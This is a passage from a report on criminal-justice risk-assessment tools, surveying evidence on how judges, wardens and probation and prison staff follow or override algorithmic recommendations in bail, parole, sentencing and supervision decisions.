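The board reports that about 23% of the people it paroles return to custody within five years, compared with nearly twice that share of everyone released. This suggests that the board could identify lower-risk people, at least with the wider powers it had when it made many of those decisions. It does not show that parole itself halves reoffending, because the board chooses people it expects to do well.

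ProPublica put the cost of a prison place at about $37,000 a year, compared with $2,200 for parole supervision. *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports a forecast by the Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, that the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034. The score rule is probably a small part of that rollback compared with the end of parole for new offences. By January 2026 the population had risen by about 1,700 since Landry took office, which was too little to show a lasting trend.

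Several legal scholars told ProPublica that the score rule might be unconstitutional, because the US Constitution forbids laws that increase a punishment after the crime. Sonja Starr of the University of Chicago argued that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence, and that the state has now tied it to a score that good behaviour cannot lower.

Louisiana's Supreme Court accepted a related argument in 2014, in *Paul Massey v. Louisiana Department of Public Safety & Corrections*. The state had applied a later law to deny Massey time off for good behaviour, and the court held that this created a significant risk of longer imprisonment. A prisoner excluded by TIGER could argue the same. The state could reply that Massey had already earned a definite reduction, whereas parole always depended on the board's judgement. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled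 on the score rule.

### A petition to the warden

In US federal prisons, a person's risk band also has legal consequences, but the law allows an exception. The First Step Act of 2018 lets many prisoners earn time credits by taking part in programmes and other approved activities. They can use the credits to move earlier to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. A tool called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) places each person in one of four bands: minimum, low, medium or high.

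Eligible prisoners in any band earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of participation, but those at medium or high risk can use the credit only if their band falls below medium or the warden grants a petition. Someone at medium risk who takes part for 720 days earns 240 days of credit but cannot use them until one of those conditions is met. PATTERN counts recent misconduct and completed programmes, so people can do more to lower their score than they can under TIGER.

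To approve a petition, the warden must find that the prisoner would not be a danger to society, has made a good-faith effort to reduce their risk through programmes or activities, and is unlikely to reoffend. The last finding sets a high bar because it conflicts with the prisoner's risk band. A warden who believes only that the prisoner has worked hard, or that supervision could manage the risk, cannot approve the petition. The warden may also be blamed if the person commits a new crime. A prisoner whose petition fails can use the prison service's ordinary grievance procedure.

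It is unclear how many petitions succeed. If wardens approve very few, medium-risk prisoners are in much the same position as Alexander, except that someone has looked at their case.

### Overrides with written reasons

Probation practitioners in England and Wales have more freedom than wardens because they can depart from their tool's output on their own judgement. They normally have to use the Effective Proposal Framework when they prepare a pre-sentence report or plan someone's release. They enter details of the person's offence, risk and needs. According to the tool's official public record, the Probation Service's *Effective Proposal Framework* (2025), the software then shortlists the sentence requirements, licence conditions and programmes whose eligibility criteria the person meets in full. In May 2023, staff created 6,182 records for court reports and 3,122 for release plans.

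The shortlist is ordered by official priorities, so programmes accredited by an expert panel appear above those that are not. Practitioners should read the whole list and choose what they think suits the person. In a few cases they have no choice, because the law imposes a condition on everyone who meets the criteria. For instance, some people convicted of burglary or theft must wear an electronic tag after release in certain police areas.

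A second list contains everything the person does not qualify for, along with options that may be unavailable locally. Lee was ineligible for the Thinking Skills Programme under the general rule of February 2025, so it would not have appeared on his shortlist. His probation officer could still have selected it from the second list, but would have had to enter a reason. The software would then have alerted the officer's manager. A national team monitors how often staff choose from the second list.

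The Probation Service clearly wants overrides to be rare. It tells practitioners to check first that they have entered the person's details correctly, and warns that an override is contrary to policy and possibly to legislation. In its example of an acceptable override, a person narrowly misses the criteria for a service, and the practitioner and a manager agree that a place can be offered. Even an override cannot guarantee Lee a place, because the judge still decides the sentence.

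Staff who accept the shortlist seem not to need a rationale, since the Probation Service mentions one only for choices from the second list. The software alerts managers only to departures from the criteria. It would not flag an officer who picks the first option without much thought or leaves out a programme for which Lee qualifies, though the pre-sentence report may explain the proposal to the court. This makes sense if the main worry is that staff will send people to unsuitable courses, but it does much less to catch an officer who follows an unsuitable recommendation.

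An officer could also change the shortlist without an override, by changing the details entered. The list depends only on those details and on local services, so one different answer about Lee's needs might add or remove a programme. Changing an answer is right when the original was wrong, but a count of overrides could miss cases in which staff changed answers to get the result they wanted.

If Lee disagrees with the proposal, he can complain to the Probation Service about the practitioner's judgement or appeal against the sentence through the courts. Neither route works well for a complaint about the criteria, because the policy officials responsible for each option set them. A practitioner who thinks a cut-off is wrong can override it for Lee, but the next person with the same details will get the same shortlist.

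### Recommendations for staff to confirm

The rules are less clear for the Digital Categorisation Service, which recommends a security category that prison staff can confirm or override. HMPPS's *Violence in Prisons Estimator* (2025), the public record of the violence estimate the service uses, says that a human decision-maker is always involved and considers a broad range of other information. It does not say who must approve an override or whether staff have to give written reasons for one. Managers monitor whether staff follow the guidance, and HMPPS plans to survey users every 18 months about how they use the estimates.

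Staff make about 133,000 category decisions a year, or more than 360 a day. A rule that a person must be involved in each one leaves open how long that person spends on it and how often they disagree with the software. Knowing both would help show whether staff make the decisions themselves or mostly approve the software's choices.

Staff get some help in judging the violence estimate. A figure of 2 means people of a similar age and record were involved in an average of two violent incidents over the following year. The screen shows how much of the figure comes from age and how much from past behaviour, and includes a warning that it may be less reliable for someone who is new to custody or has committed a serious assault. A newly arrived 21-year-old who has never been in prison before has no record of behaviour in custody, so staff have good reason to give the estimate less weight.

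Officers also need to avoid counting the same evidence twice. In an example from HMPPS, the software may recommend a higher security category for a prisoner who has committed many assaults in custody and has a high estimate. The estimate is calculated partly from those assaults, so it does not independently confirm that the prisoner is dangerous. An officer who treats the assaults and the estimate as separate reasons will overstate the case for stricter security.

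HMPPS tested the estimator on records from 2019 and found that it predicted violence much better than a prisoner's past assault rate. That supports using it as an input, but the test did not check whether the recommended categories are right. A prisoner who disagrees with a category can complain within the prison, seek help from its Independent Monitoring Board, take an unresolved complaint to the Prison and Probation Ombudsman or, in serious cases, go to court. These routes all start after the decision, and they work better if the prisoner knows what the software recommended and why.

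Michigan was due to begin testing a new classification system at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. Its four security levels affect how freely prisoners can move, how closely staff supervise them and whether they can join some education and training. Cartwright (2026) reports in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the state developed the system with Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation, and expects it to predict violence about 30% more accurately. The state did not explain in its announcement how it calculated that figure, what information the system uses or whether staff can override a classification.

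The current system uses information collected at scheduled intervals, while the new one can analyse data continuously. This could help a prisoner whose behaviour has improved since the last review. Continuous analysis also makes the rules on overrides more important. If an officer places someone at a lower level than the system recommends and the system repeats its recommendation the following week, Michigan will need to decide whether the officer's decision stands or has to be justified again.

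## When judges override recommendations

In American bail courts, judges can usually depart from a risk tool's recommendation for any reason. They decide so many cases that researchers can compare thousands of decisions with what a tool recommended. These comparisons can show how often judges depart from recommendations, whether their decisions are stricter or more lenient than recommended, and whether the departures improve outcomes. A county that knows only that its judges override a tool in 30% of cases cannot tell whether to encourage or stop the overrides.

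Much of the evidence concerns the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for decisions about release before trial. It uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and criminal record, and does not use race or gender (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024, *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*). The tool scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest separately, each from 1 to 6, and has a warning flag for violence. Each jurisdiction draws up its own table for turning the scores into a recommendation, so people with identical scores can get different recommendations in different places.

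### How often judges depart, and in which direction

Bechtel and colleagues studied 8,486 people who entered jail in a large county in the south-eastern United States in 2017 and 2018. Pretrial officers recommended detention for 78% of them, but judges detained only 39%. Judges overrode 47% of the recommendations, and about nine in ten of those decisions were less restrictive than recommended.

New York City's judges, by contrast, tended to be stricter than their tool recommended. The city's Release Assessment predicts only whether a person will return to court, because New York law does not let judges set bail on grounds of public safety. In *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) examined 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on recognizance, meaning release without bail or supervision, for 88% of defendants. Where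 the tool recommended it, judges granted release on recognizance in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of non-violent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. They set bail or ordered detention in another 41% of those violent felony cases.

This contrast does not prove that New York's judges are harsher. A judge who detained 39% of defendants would look lenient compared with officers who recommended detention for 78%, but harsh compared with a tool that recommended release for 88%. The officers in the south-eastern county also added the recommendations to detain themselves, because the local PSA table contained none.

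Judges departed from recommendations less often in two other places. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers a large mid-Atlantic city with its own tool. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received the PSA in half of cases.

| Place and period | Departures | Direction | Source |
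|---|---|---|---|
| South-eastern county, 2017–2018 | 47% of decisions | Mostly downward | Bechtel and colleagues |
| Dane County, from mid-2017 | 25% of decisions when the judge saw the PSA | Mostly downward | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
| Mid-Atlantic city, 2016–2020 | 18% of decisions | Mixed | Angelova and colleagues |
| New York City, 2021–2023 | 17% to 70% of release recommendations, depending on the charge | Upward | Goh and colleagues |

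The mid-Atlantic judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain but only 12% of recommendations to release. Because the tool recommended release for about 84% of defendants, there were roughly ten overrides toward detention and nine toward release for every 100 people. The difference in override rates therefore doesn't show that the judges were more lenient than the tool overall.

A judge can also agree with a tool without being influenced by it. In Dane County, the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of the cases where the judge had not seen it. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. Goh and colleagues had no such comparison and warn that New York's judges may not have looked at the recommendation. Judges' own accounts are not a good substitute for this comparison, including the survey Bechtel and colleagues cite, in which 80% of judges said the PSA "always"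 or "often" informed their decisions.

Even a change that comes after a tool is introduced may have another cause. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that most of the changes in release conditions happened before staff had completed the PSA report, so it could have had only a small effect on judges.

Averages also hide large differences between judges. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. A judge's age, area and previous job helped to predict how often they followed the recommendations, but the data could not explain half of the variation. In New York, a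 person charged with a non-violent felony and recommended for release had a 72% chance of being released in the Bronx and about a 40% chance in Manhattan. Prosecutors' policies may account for some of that gap, since each borough has its own district attorney.

*Detention or Dissent* (Torres, Vaughn and Williams, 2025) reports on 330 virtual detention hearings observed in one New Jersey courtroom. The judges often departed from the PSA, and they either detained most defendants or released them under the strictest monitoring, including some whom the tool rated lower risk. They were more likely to depart from the tool when a person was already under monitoring or faced several charges. New Jersey holds detention hearings when a prosecutor asks for detention, so these cases were probably harder than those in a typical bail court.

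### How a recommendation shifts blame

A risk score estimates what a person will do, and a recommendation adds an official view of how the judge should respond. Most places introduce both at once, but Kentucky's judges already had risk levels when the state added recommendations in June 2011. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used that sequence to separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the risk levels.

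The new policy advised judges not to require money bail from people at low or moderate risk. It made no such recommendation for people at high risk, so Albright used them as a comparison group. Between 2011 and 2013, decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases, relative to the high-risk group.

The recommendation may not account for all of that rise, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Albright therefore looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. A jump in decisions there shows that judges are using the level. By comparing the jump before and after the policy, Albright estimated that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the cases in which they had not, the recommendation itself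 increased lenient decisions by 30–40% among people close to the boundary between moderate and high risk.

Albright also looked at people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. A judge could learn almost nothing new about them from a "low risk" label, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright argues that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to a judge, because if the judge follows it and the person commits a crime, part of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. The rule for setting thresholds shows how this could change a decision. Suppose a judge gives a bad release four times the weight of a needless detention, and so detains anyone whose risk is above 20%. If a recommendation to release halves the weight of a bad release, the ratio falls to two to one and the threshold rises to 33%. The judge would now release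 a defendant whose risk they put at 25%, although that estimate has not changed.

The Kentucky results fit this account and count against the view that a tool affects judges only by improving their predictions. They do not prove that blame was the reason, because the same rise would have occurred if judges read the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted, or followed it because that was easiest.

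Other studies that Albright cites also find that recommendations themselves influence decisions. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found that when someone miscalculated the sentence recommended by official guidelines, judges' sentences moved in the direction of the mistake. Hausman (2024) found that releases by US immigration authorities fell by half after their tool stopped recommending release, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

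Judges have described how a score can protect them from criticism. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts between July 2022 and July 2023. One admitted to citing a score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. Several feared a news story about someone they had released, and in two of the courts the judges had to stand for re-election. Judges therefore took a political risk when they released someone against a high score, but almost none when they detained someone despite a low score, because no comparable process exposed needless detentions.

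Esthappan concluded that judges use scores selectively, relying on them when they help defend a decision and setting them aside when they do not. Time pressure also mattered, as one judge looked for the reasons behind a high score when there was time to read the file but otherwise relied on the number.

Some of this selectivity could be sound judgement. One judge ignored a high score for a 62-year-old man found with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because the score reflected a long criminal history. The same judge detained a man with a low score because his gun had an extended magazine, which the score did not account for. Interviews can show how judges reason about such cases, but not whether the decisions were right.

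Fear of blame is probably one of several reasons judges override recommendations. If it were the main reason, most overrides would be upward. That pattern fits New York, but judges in Dane County and the south-eastern county mostly departed downward. Fear of blame may matter most where a tool recommends release for someone facing a serious charge.

The effect of a recommendation can also fade. Megan Stevenson, the economist who criticised TIGER's inputs, published an evaluation of the Kentucky reform in 2018. According to Esthappan, Stevenson found that judges' use of the tool rose sharply and then, as administrative support for it weakened, fell just as sharply. Albright's later work identifies the recommendation's effect over roughly the first two years, so it does not show that the effect lasted.

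### Why nobody sees the full result of an override

When a tool recommends release and the judge detains the defendant, nobody can find out whether the override prevented an attack or was a mistake, because the defendant was in jail. In a downward override, the judge releases someone the tool recommended detaining, so the court can see what happens next.

Court records include every known offence by people released against a recommendation, but they don't identify the detained people who would have behaved well if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it distorts any simple count of errors.

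Researchers cannot safely infer how detained people would have behaved from released people with the same score, because the judge may have detained someone over a fact the tool never received, such as a threat against a witness. Angelova and colleagues show that the share of judges in their data who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether all, some or none of the detained people would have offended.

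Some researchers get round the problem by choosing at random which cases come with a recommendation. Imagine two random groups of 1,000 defendants. Without a tool, the judge releases 750 people and 600 of them stay out of trouble. With the tool, the judge again releases 750, but 620 stay out of trouble:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released and stayed out of trouble | 600 | 620 |
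| Released and offended | 150 | 130 |
| Not released | 250 | 250 |

Nobody knows how many of the 250 people in each group would have behaved well if released, but the number should be about the same in both because the groups were formed at random. So if the judge released 20 more such people with the tool, the judge must have wrongly held 20 fewer. The judge also released 20 fewer people who went on to offend, so the tool prevented 40 mistakes in total. The method measures the difference in errors between the groups even though the number of errors in each is unknown.

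### The Dane County trial

Dane County ran the first randomised trial of a risk tool in real bail decisions. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not manipulate the case numbers, because a clerk assigned them in sequence. The judge usually chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a person who signs a promise to return to court.

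*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from 1,891 cases. The PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Imai and colleagues suggest, from preliminary data, that it may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men at higher risk.

Four years later, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) published the results of the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found that the PSA changed decisions modestly. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the PSA, compared with 58% when the judge did not. Most of the difference came from low cash bail ($500 or less).

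These changes had no measurable effect on outcomes. About 28% of defendants in the PSA group committed a new offence, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial also found no effect on violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The PSA may have been poor at separating higher-risk from lower-risk people in Dane County, where rates of missed court dates rose only slightly with the scores. Bail may also have had little influence on behaviour, since they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If so, even perfect predictions could not have improved outcomes much.

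Ben-Michael and colleagues reanalysed the early data to test whether the judge's overrides helped. They compared the actual decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed every PSA recommendation. Because no defendants had received decisions from the PSA alone, they could calculate only a range for its error rate. The range was narrow enough to show that the PSA made more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and new violent offences. In particular, following it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. They also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and it too did worse than the judge.

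This is the best evidence that overrides can correct a tool, but much of the benefit came from judges being less harsh than the tool. In cases where the judge did not see the PSA, the tool recommended cash bail for 36% and the judge imposed it in 25%. Imai and colleagues had already calculated that the recommendations were too harsh unless a new offence or missed court date did enough harm to justify them. The county could have prevented some of these mistakes by changing the table that turned scores into recommendations, instead of leaving judges to override them one at a time.

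Other judges might also have responded differently. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from the trial to simulate decisions by judges with various biases, and examines how those biases would change the estimated effect of the PSA. The Dane County result is strong evidence about the PSA in that court, but weaker evidence about algorithmic tools in general.

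### The minority of judges who beat the algorithm

An influential study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) had given reformers reason to expect more from risk tools. They trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases and simulated the results of letting it make the decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools and judges, reports that the model could have cut crime, measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7%, or detention by up to 41.9%. Judges were releasing people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%.

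The simulation removed judges, but most courts let them override algorithmic recommendations. Angelova and colleagues examined whether this discretion helps, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. Shift timing determined which judge took a case, so defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) among those defendants with the misconduct they would expect if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. This avoids penalising judges for being more lenient than the tool's designers, because a judge can do worse than the algorithm only by releasing defendants who are more likely to commit misconduct.

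Angelova and colleagues still had to estimate the misconduct rate among everyone the algorithm would have released, including people whom judges had detained. Suppose that, among people with scores below a cut-off, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 14%. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 16% for the whole group. The method works because judges receive similar defendants, but it also assumes that the trend continues beyond the observed release rates. The researchers tried several ways of extending the trend and got similar results.

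In a study published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, Angelova and colleagues found that judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges overrode the algorithm no more accurately than if they had picked people at random. The main finding had not changed since the 2023 version of the study.

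The successful judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for similar defendants. They also had similar politics and years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their success probably came from how they used facts the algorithm lacked. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the others put more weight on demographic facts such as race.

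A court cannot let only the best 10% of judges override recommendations and require the rest to follow them, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify most of that 10% reliably. Judges in this city usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. Judges with time to hear from the defence might learn more useful information, or only be distracted more.

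The study and the Dane County research, in which the judge made fewer mistakes than the PSA, measured different things, so their results may not conflict. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the PSA's actual recommendations, including how often it recommended cash bail, while Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant and tested only who was chosen for release. A tool can rank people better than a judge and still make more mistakes if its threshold is too strict. The tools and places also differed, so the PSA in Dane County may simply have been less accurate than the other tool.

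Later research on the New York data has also narrowed the case against judges. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing these judges' decisions with a model's where they made such mistakes improved results. Whether replacing every judge's decisions would help depended on how one weighed detention against misconduct.

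### Sentencing judges have more than one aim

An override is much harder to call wrong at sentencing than at bail. A bail judge who ignores a prediction may have misjudged the risk, but a sentencing judge may accept the prediction and still depart from the recommendation, because a sentence is also meant to punish the offence and deter others.

Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003 that recommends alternatives to prison for people at low risk of reoffending. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied how judges responded, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the results. A person's age, marital status and employment helped predict when judges would be more lenient than the tool recommended. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than others with the same recommendation. The tool's influence on sentences weakened over time, which suggests that judges did not become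 more dependent on it.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The legislature may have been willing to accept that increase, since it wanted to keep low-risk people out of prison. The simulation is tentative because it assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned some people for good reasons that the score left out, reoffending would have risen by more than the simulation estimated.

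The American Constitution Society (2018) reported a similar gap between recommendations and results in two states. The states' tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants but had little effect on judges' decisions to incarcerate, and some judges followed the tools much more closely than others. Pennsylvania introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in 2020. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of how the state's judges used it, found that they overwhelmingly ignored its recommendations, and describes this as a form of professional resistance. Decisions by judges who never consult a tool would count as overrides in the data, even though those judges are not using their discretion to correct it.

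### Whether overrides widen racial gaps

New York offers the clearest recent evidence that departures can create disparities that were not in the recommendations. In violent felony cases, the Release Assessment recommended release on recognizance for 78% of Black and Hispanic defendants and 77% of white defendants. Judges responded to those recommendations very differently:

| Violent felony cases recommended for release | Released on recognizance | Given bail or detained |
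|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 26% | 44% |
| Hispanic defendants | 32% | 39% |
| White defendants | 43% | 29% |

When Goh and colleagues accounted for other differences between cases, the gap in release between Black and white defendants fell from 17 percentage points to 9. They attribute much of the original gap to double counting. A criminal record or unstable housing already lowers a person's score on the Release Assessment, but judges counted these facts again even when the person still scored well enough to be recommended for release. Judges were almost half as likely to follow a release recommendation for people with no current address as for people with stable housing.

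Some of these overrides may have been more reasonable than the figures suggest. State law requires judges to consider factors the tool leaves out, including any history of gun use and whether the alleged offence caused serious harm. The data also did not include the exact charge. The remaining 9-point gap therefore does not prove deliberate bias, though judges can cause a disparity without intending to.

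Among people whom the tool recommended for release and judges released, 90% attended every court date. The figure was 92% for those facing violent felony charges, which makes it hard to justify detaining people as likely to flee because of such charges. But the missing-outcome problem also affects this evidence. Judges set bail or ordered detention for about four in ten of the people recommended for release in violent felony cases, and nobody can observe whether those who stayed in jail would have attended as reliably.

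Overrides do not always work against Black defendants. In the south-eastern county, officers recommended detention for 80% of people of colour and 66% of white people. Judges followed the recommendations at almost the same rate for both groups, 53% and 54%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the gap in detention would have been 14 percentage points. Whether overrides widen or narrow a racial gap depends partly on how large a gap the recommendations already contain.

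The RAND study by Anwar and colleagues compared judges who usually followed release recommendations with judges who seldom did. The first group released more than three times as many defendants, yet reoffending among everyone assigned to them was no higher, and racial gaps in detention were smaller. Counting everyone assigned to a judge, including those detained, avoids the missing-outcome problem, provided that both groups of judges receive similar defendants. If they do, many overrides of release recommendations kept people in jail without making the public safer.

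Courts may still have reason to let judges override recommendations, because tools sometimes work from incomplete or incorrect records. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Simple rules based on facts such as age and criminal record could reproduce most of each magistrate's decisions. The researchers then read a sample of the files that no good rule could explain. Every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or case details missing from the database.

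In those cases, a person can add something a formula would miss. In ordinary cases, the magistrates' decisions were much less consistent. Each magistrate treated similar defendants alike 76% of the time, but two different magistrates reached the same decision on similar defendants only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or under, so whether a young defendant went home could depend almost entirely on which of the two was on duty.

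## When prison and probation staff override scores

Prison and probation staff usually override scores out of public view, whereas a magistrate decides in a courtroom, where the defence can object. Many agencies therefore require a manager to approve staff overrides. Staff can also get a different result without a formal override by changing one of the facts that go into the score, and a manager who reviews only overrides would not see this.

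### Changing the facts instead of the result

For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in American pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia. Virginia's pretrial officers interview defendants in jail, fill in a risk assessment tool and send the court a recommendation to release or detain. An officer who disagrees with the tool can record an override and explain it to the court in writing. State guidelines say officers should override no more than 15% of recommendations. Officers can avoid this limit by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances in the report without recording an override.

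Changing an input is harder to detect than overriding a score. One officer told Riley about the employment and drug history inputs in cases close to the line between release and detention: "I will go back and play with it and change it". The officer said that the change usually made no difference to the recommendation, and that when it did, they kept it only if it seemed legitimate.

Officers can also reach different scores in good faith, because the definitions are loose. One officer counted a defendant as employed at 20 hours a week, including informal work, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. In the invented tool from the first section, a steady job is the difference between a score of 40% and one of 48%. If Lee did odd jobs for 25 hours a week, his score would depend on which officer interviewed him, and neither officer would record an override.

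Some defendants get no score. Pretrial officers suspected that jail staff sometimes avoided arranging an interview by falsely reporting that the defendant had declined it. Judges may then interpret the missing score as a refusal to cooperate.

Kentucky has removed much of this discretion by calculating scores in state-run call centres, using a tool that needs no interview. But its pretrial officers write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug use, and can use them to persuade a judge not to follow the recommendation. Another area had no formal override policy, but its head of pretrial services brought cake to the judges' meetings and arranged for supervisors to add written accounts to the case papers.

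As with England's Effective Proposal Framework, official override rates therefore give only a minimum for how often staff depart from a tool.

### Policy overrides and professional overrides

A policy override is based on a category named in the rules, such as people convicted of a sexual offence. The rules may require staff to change the level for everyone in the category or only permit it. A professional override, also called a discretionary or clinical override, is based on a staff member's judgement about one person.

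US federal probation officers use both policy and discretionary overrides. They assess people under supervision with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which scores 15 factors for a total of 0 to 18 and assigns one of four risk levels. During the period researchers have studied, policy overrides covered people with sexual offence convictions, persistent violence, severe mental illness, or a long criminal record at a young age. An officer who wanted to change the level for any other reason had to write a full justification. A supervisor had to approve every override.

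Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, examined 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the risk level for 10.6% of them, and about 99% of these overrides raised it. Just over half were policy overrides, mostly for sexual offences, and the rest were professional overrides.

The sexual offence policy made the largest changes. It put 93% of the people it affected in the highest level, including most of those the PCRA had rated low risk. Professional overrides usually moved a person up by one level.

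### Whether the new levels predict better

If officers know something important that the tool misses, the levels they choose should predict new arrests better than the original ones. Cohen and colleagues tested this by sorting the same 27,480 overridden people first by their PCRA level and then by the level the officer chose:

| Level | New arrest within two years, by PCRA level | New arrest within two years, by level after override | People at this PCRA level | People at this level after override |
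|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% | 12,766 | 175 |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% | 9,452 | 5,503 |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% | 5,229 | 4,801 |
| High | 18.2% | 16.9% | 33 | 17,001 |

The PCRA levels separated people fairly well, apart from the tiny high-risk group. After the overrides, people at the moderate and high levels had the same arrest rate. Of the people officers had moved to the highest level, 16.9% had a new arrest, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study.

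The overrides reduced the AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, from 0.67 to 0.56. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person without one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The AUC fell much more for sexual offence overrides (0.66 to 0.51) than for professional ones (0.67 to 0.63).

Closer supervision might explain part of this result. Suppose the PCRA gives each of 100 people a 7% risk of arrest, but an officer correctly sees that their real risk is 14%. The officer raises their supervision level, and the extra supervision halves their risk. Seven people are arrested, as the PCRA predicted, so the officer appears to have been wrong.

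Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15% under both sets of levels. But both sets contain the same people and the same arrests, so the rate would have been the same whether or not the explanation was right. An earlier study that they cite gives better evidence. In 58,524 federal assessments, people whose levels were overridden had new arrests at about the same rate as others with the same original level. Supervision could explain this only if it almost exactly cancelled out the extra risk that officers had spotted. More likely, most of the overrides added no useful information.

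The researchers counted arrests for any crime, which weakens their evidence against the sexual offence policy. An agency might reasonably supervise someone closely to prevent a rare but very serious offence, even if that person is unlikely to be arrested for anything else. But a policy that puts almost everyone it covers at the same level cannot help officers decide who needs the most attention. The federal system has since changed its policy, and officers must now complete a thorough background investigation before assigning these people a supervision level.

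### The Level of Service studies

Most of the other evidence comes from Canada, where many services use the Level of Service tools. These combine a person's criminal record with needs such as problems with family or friends, and staff can override the result.

*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) used records on 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff overrode the inventory's risk level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of the overrides raised it. The new levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

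Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, found a similar pattern among about 26,000 people. According to Cohen and colleagues, staff in that study overrode the risk level for 35.1% of people convicted of sexual offences and 15.1% of others. They raised the level for 14.9% of the whole sample and lowered it for 1.6%, and predictions were less accurate after the overrides for every type of reoffending measured.

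Staff override young people's scores even more often in some places. In one part of Quebec, they overrode the scores of 32.5% of 597 young people, nearly always upward, without improving prediction (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023, *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*). In Ohio, staff overrode scores for only 7% of 11,008 young people, and the loss of accuracy was small enough to be due to chance, according to a 2015 study by McCafferty that Cohen and colleagues summarise.

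Among 3,646 Canadian adults, by contrast, staff overrode only 6.5% of risk levels, lowering 144 and raising 93 (Guay and Parent, 2018). Predictions for the people affected still became less accurate, so a preference for strictness cannot be the only reason overrides reduce accuracy.

### Parole officers in Georgia

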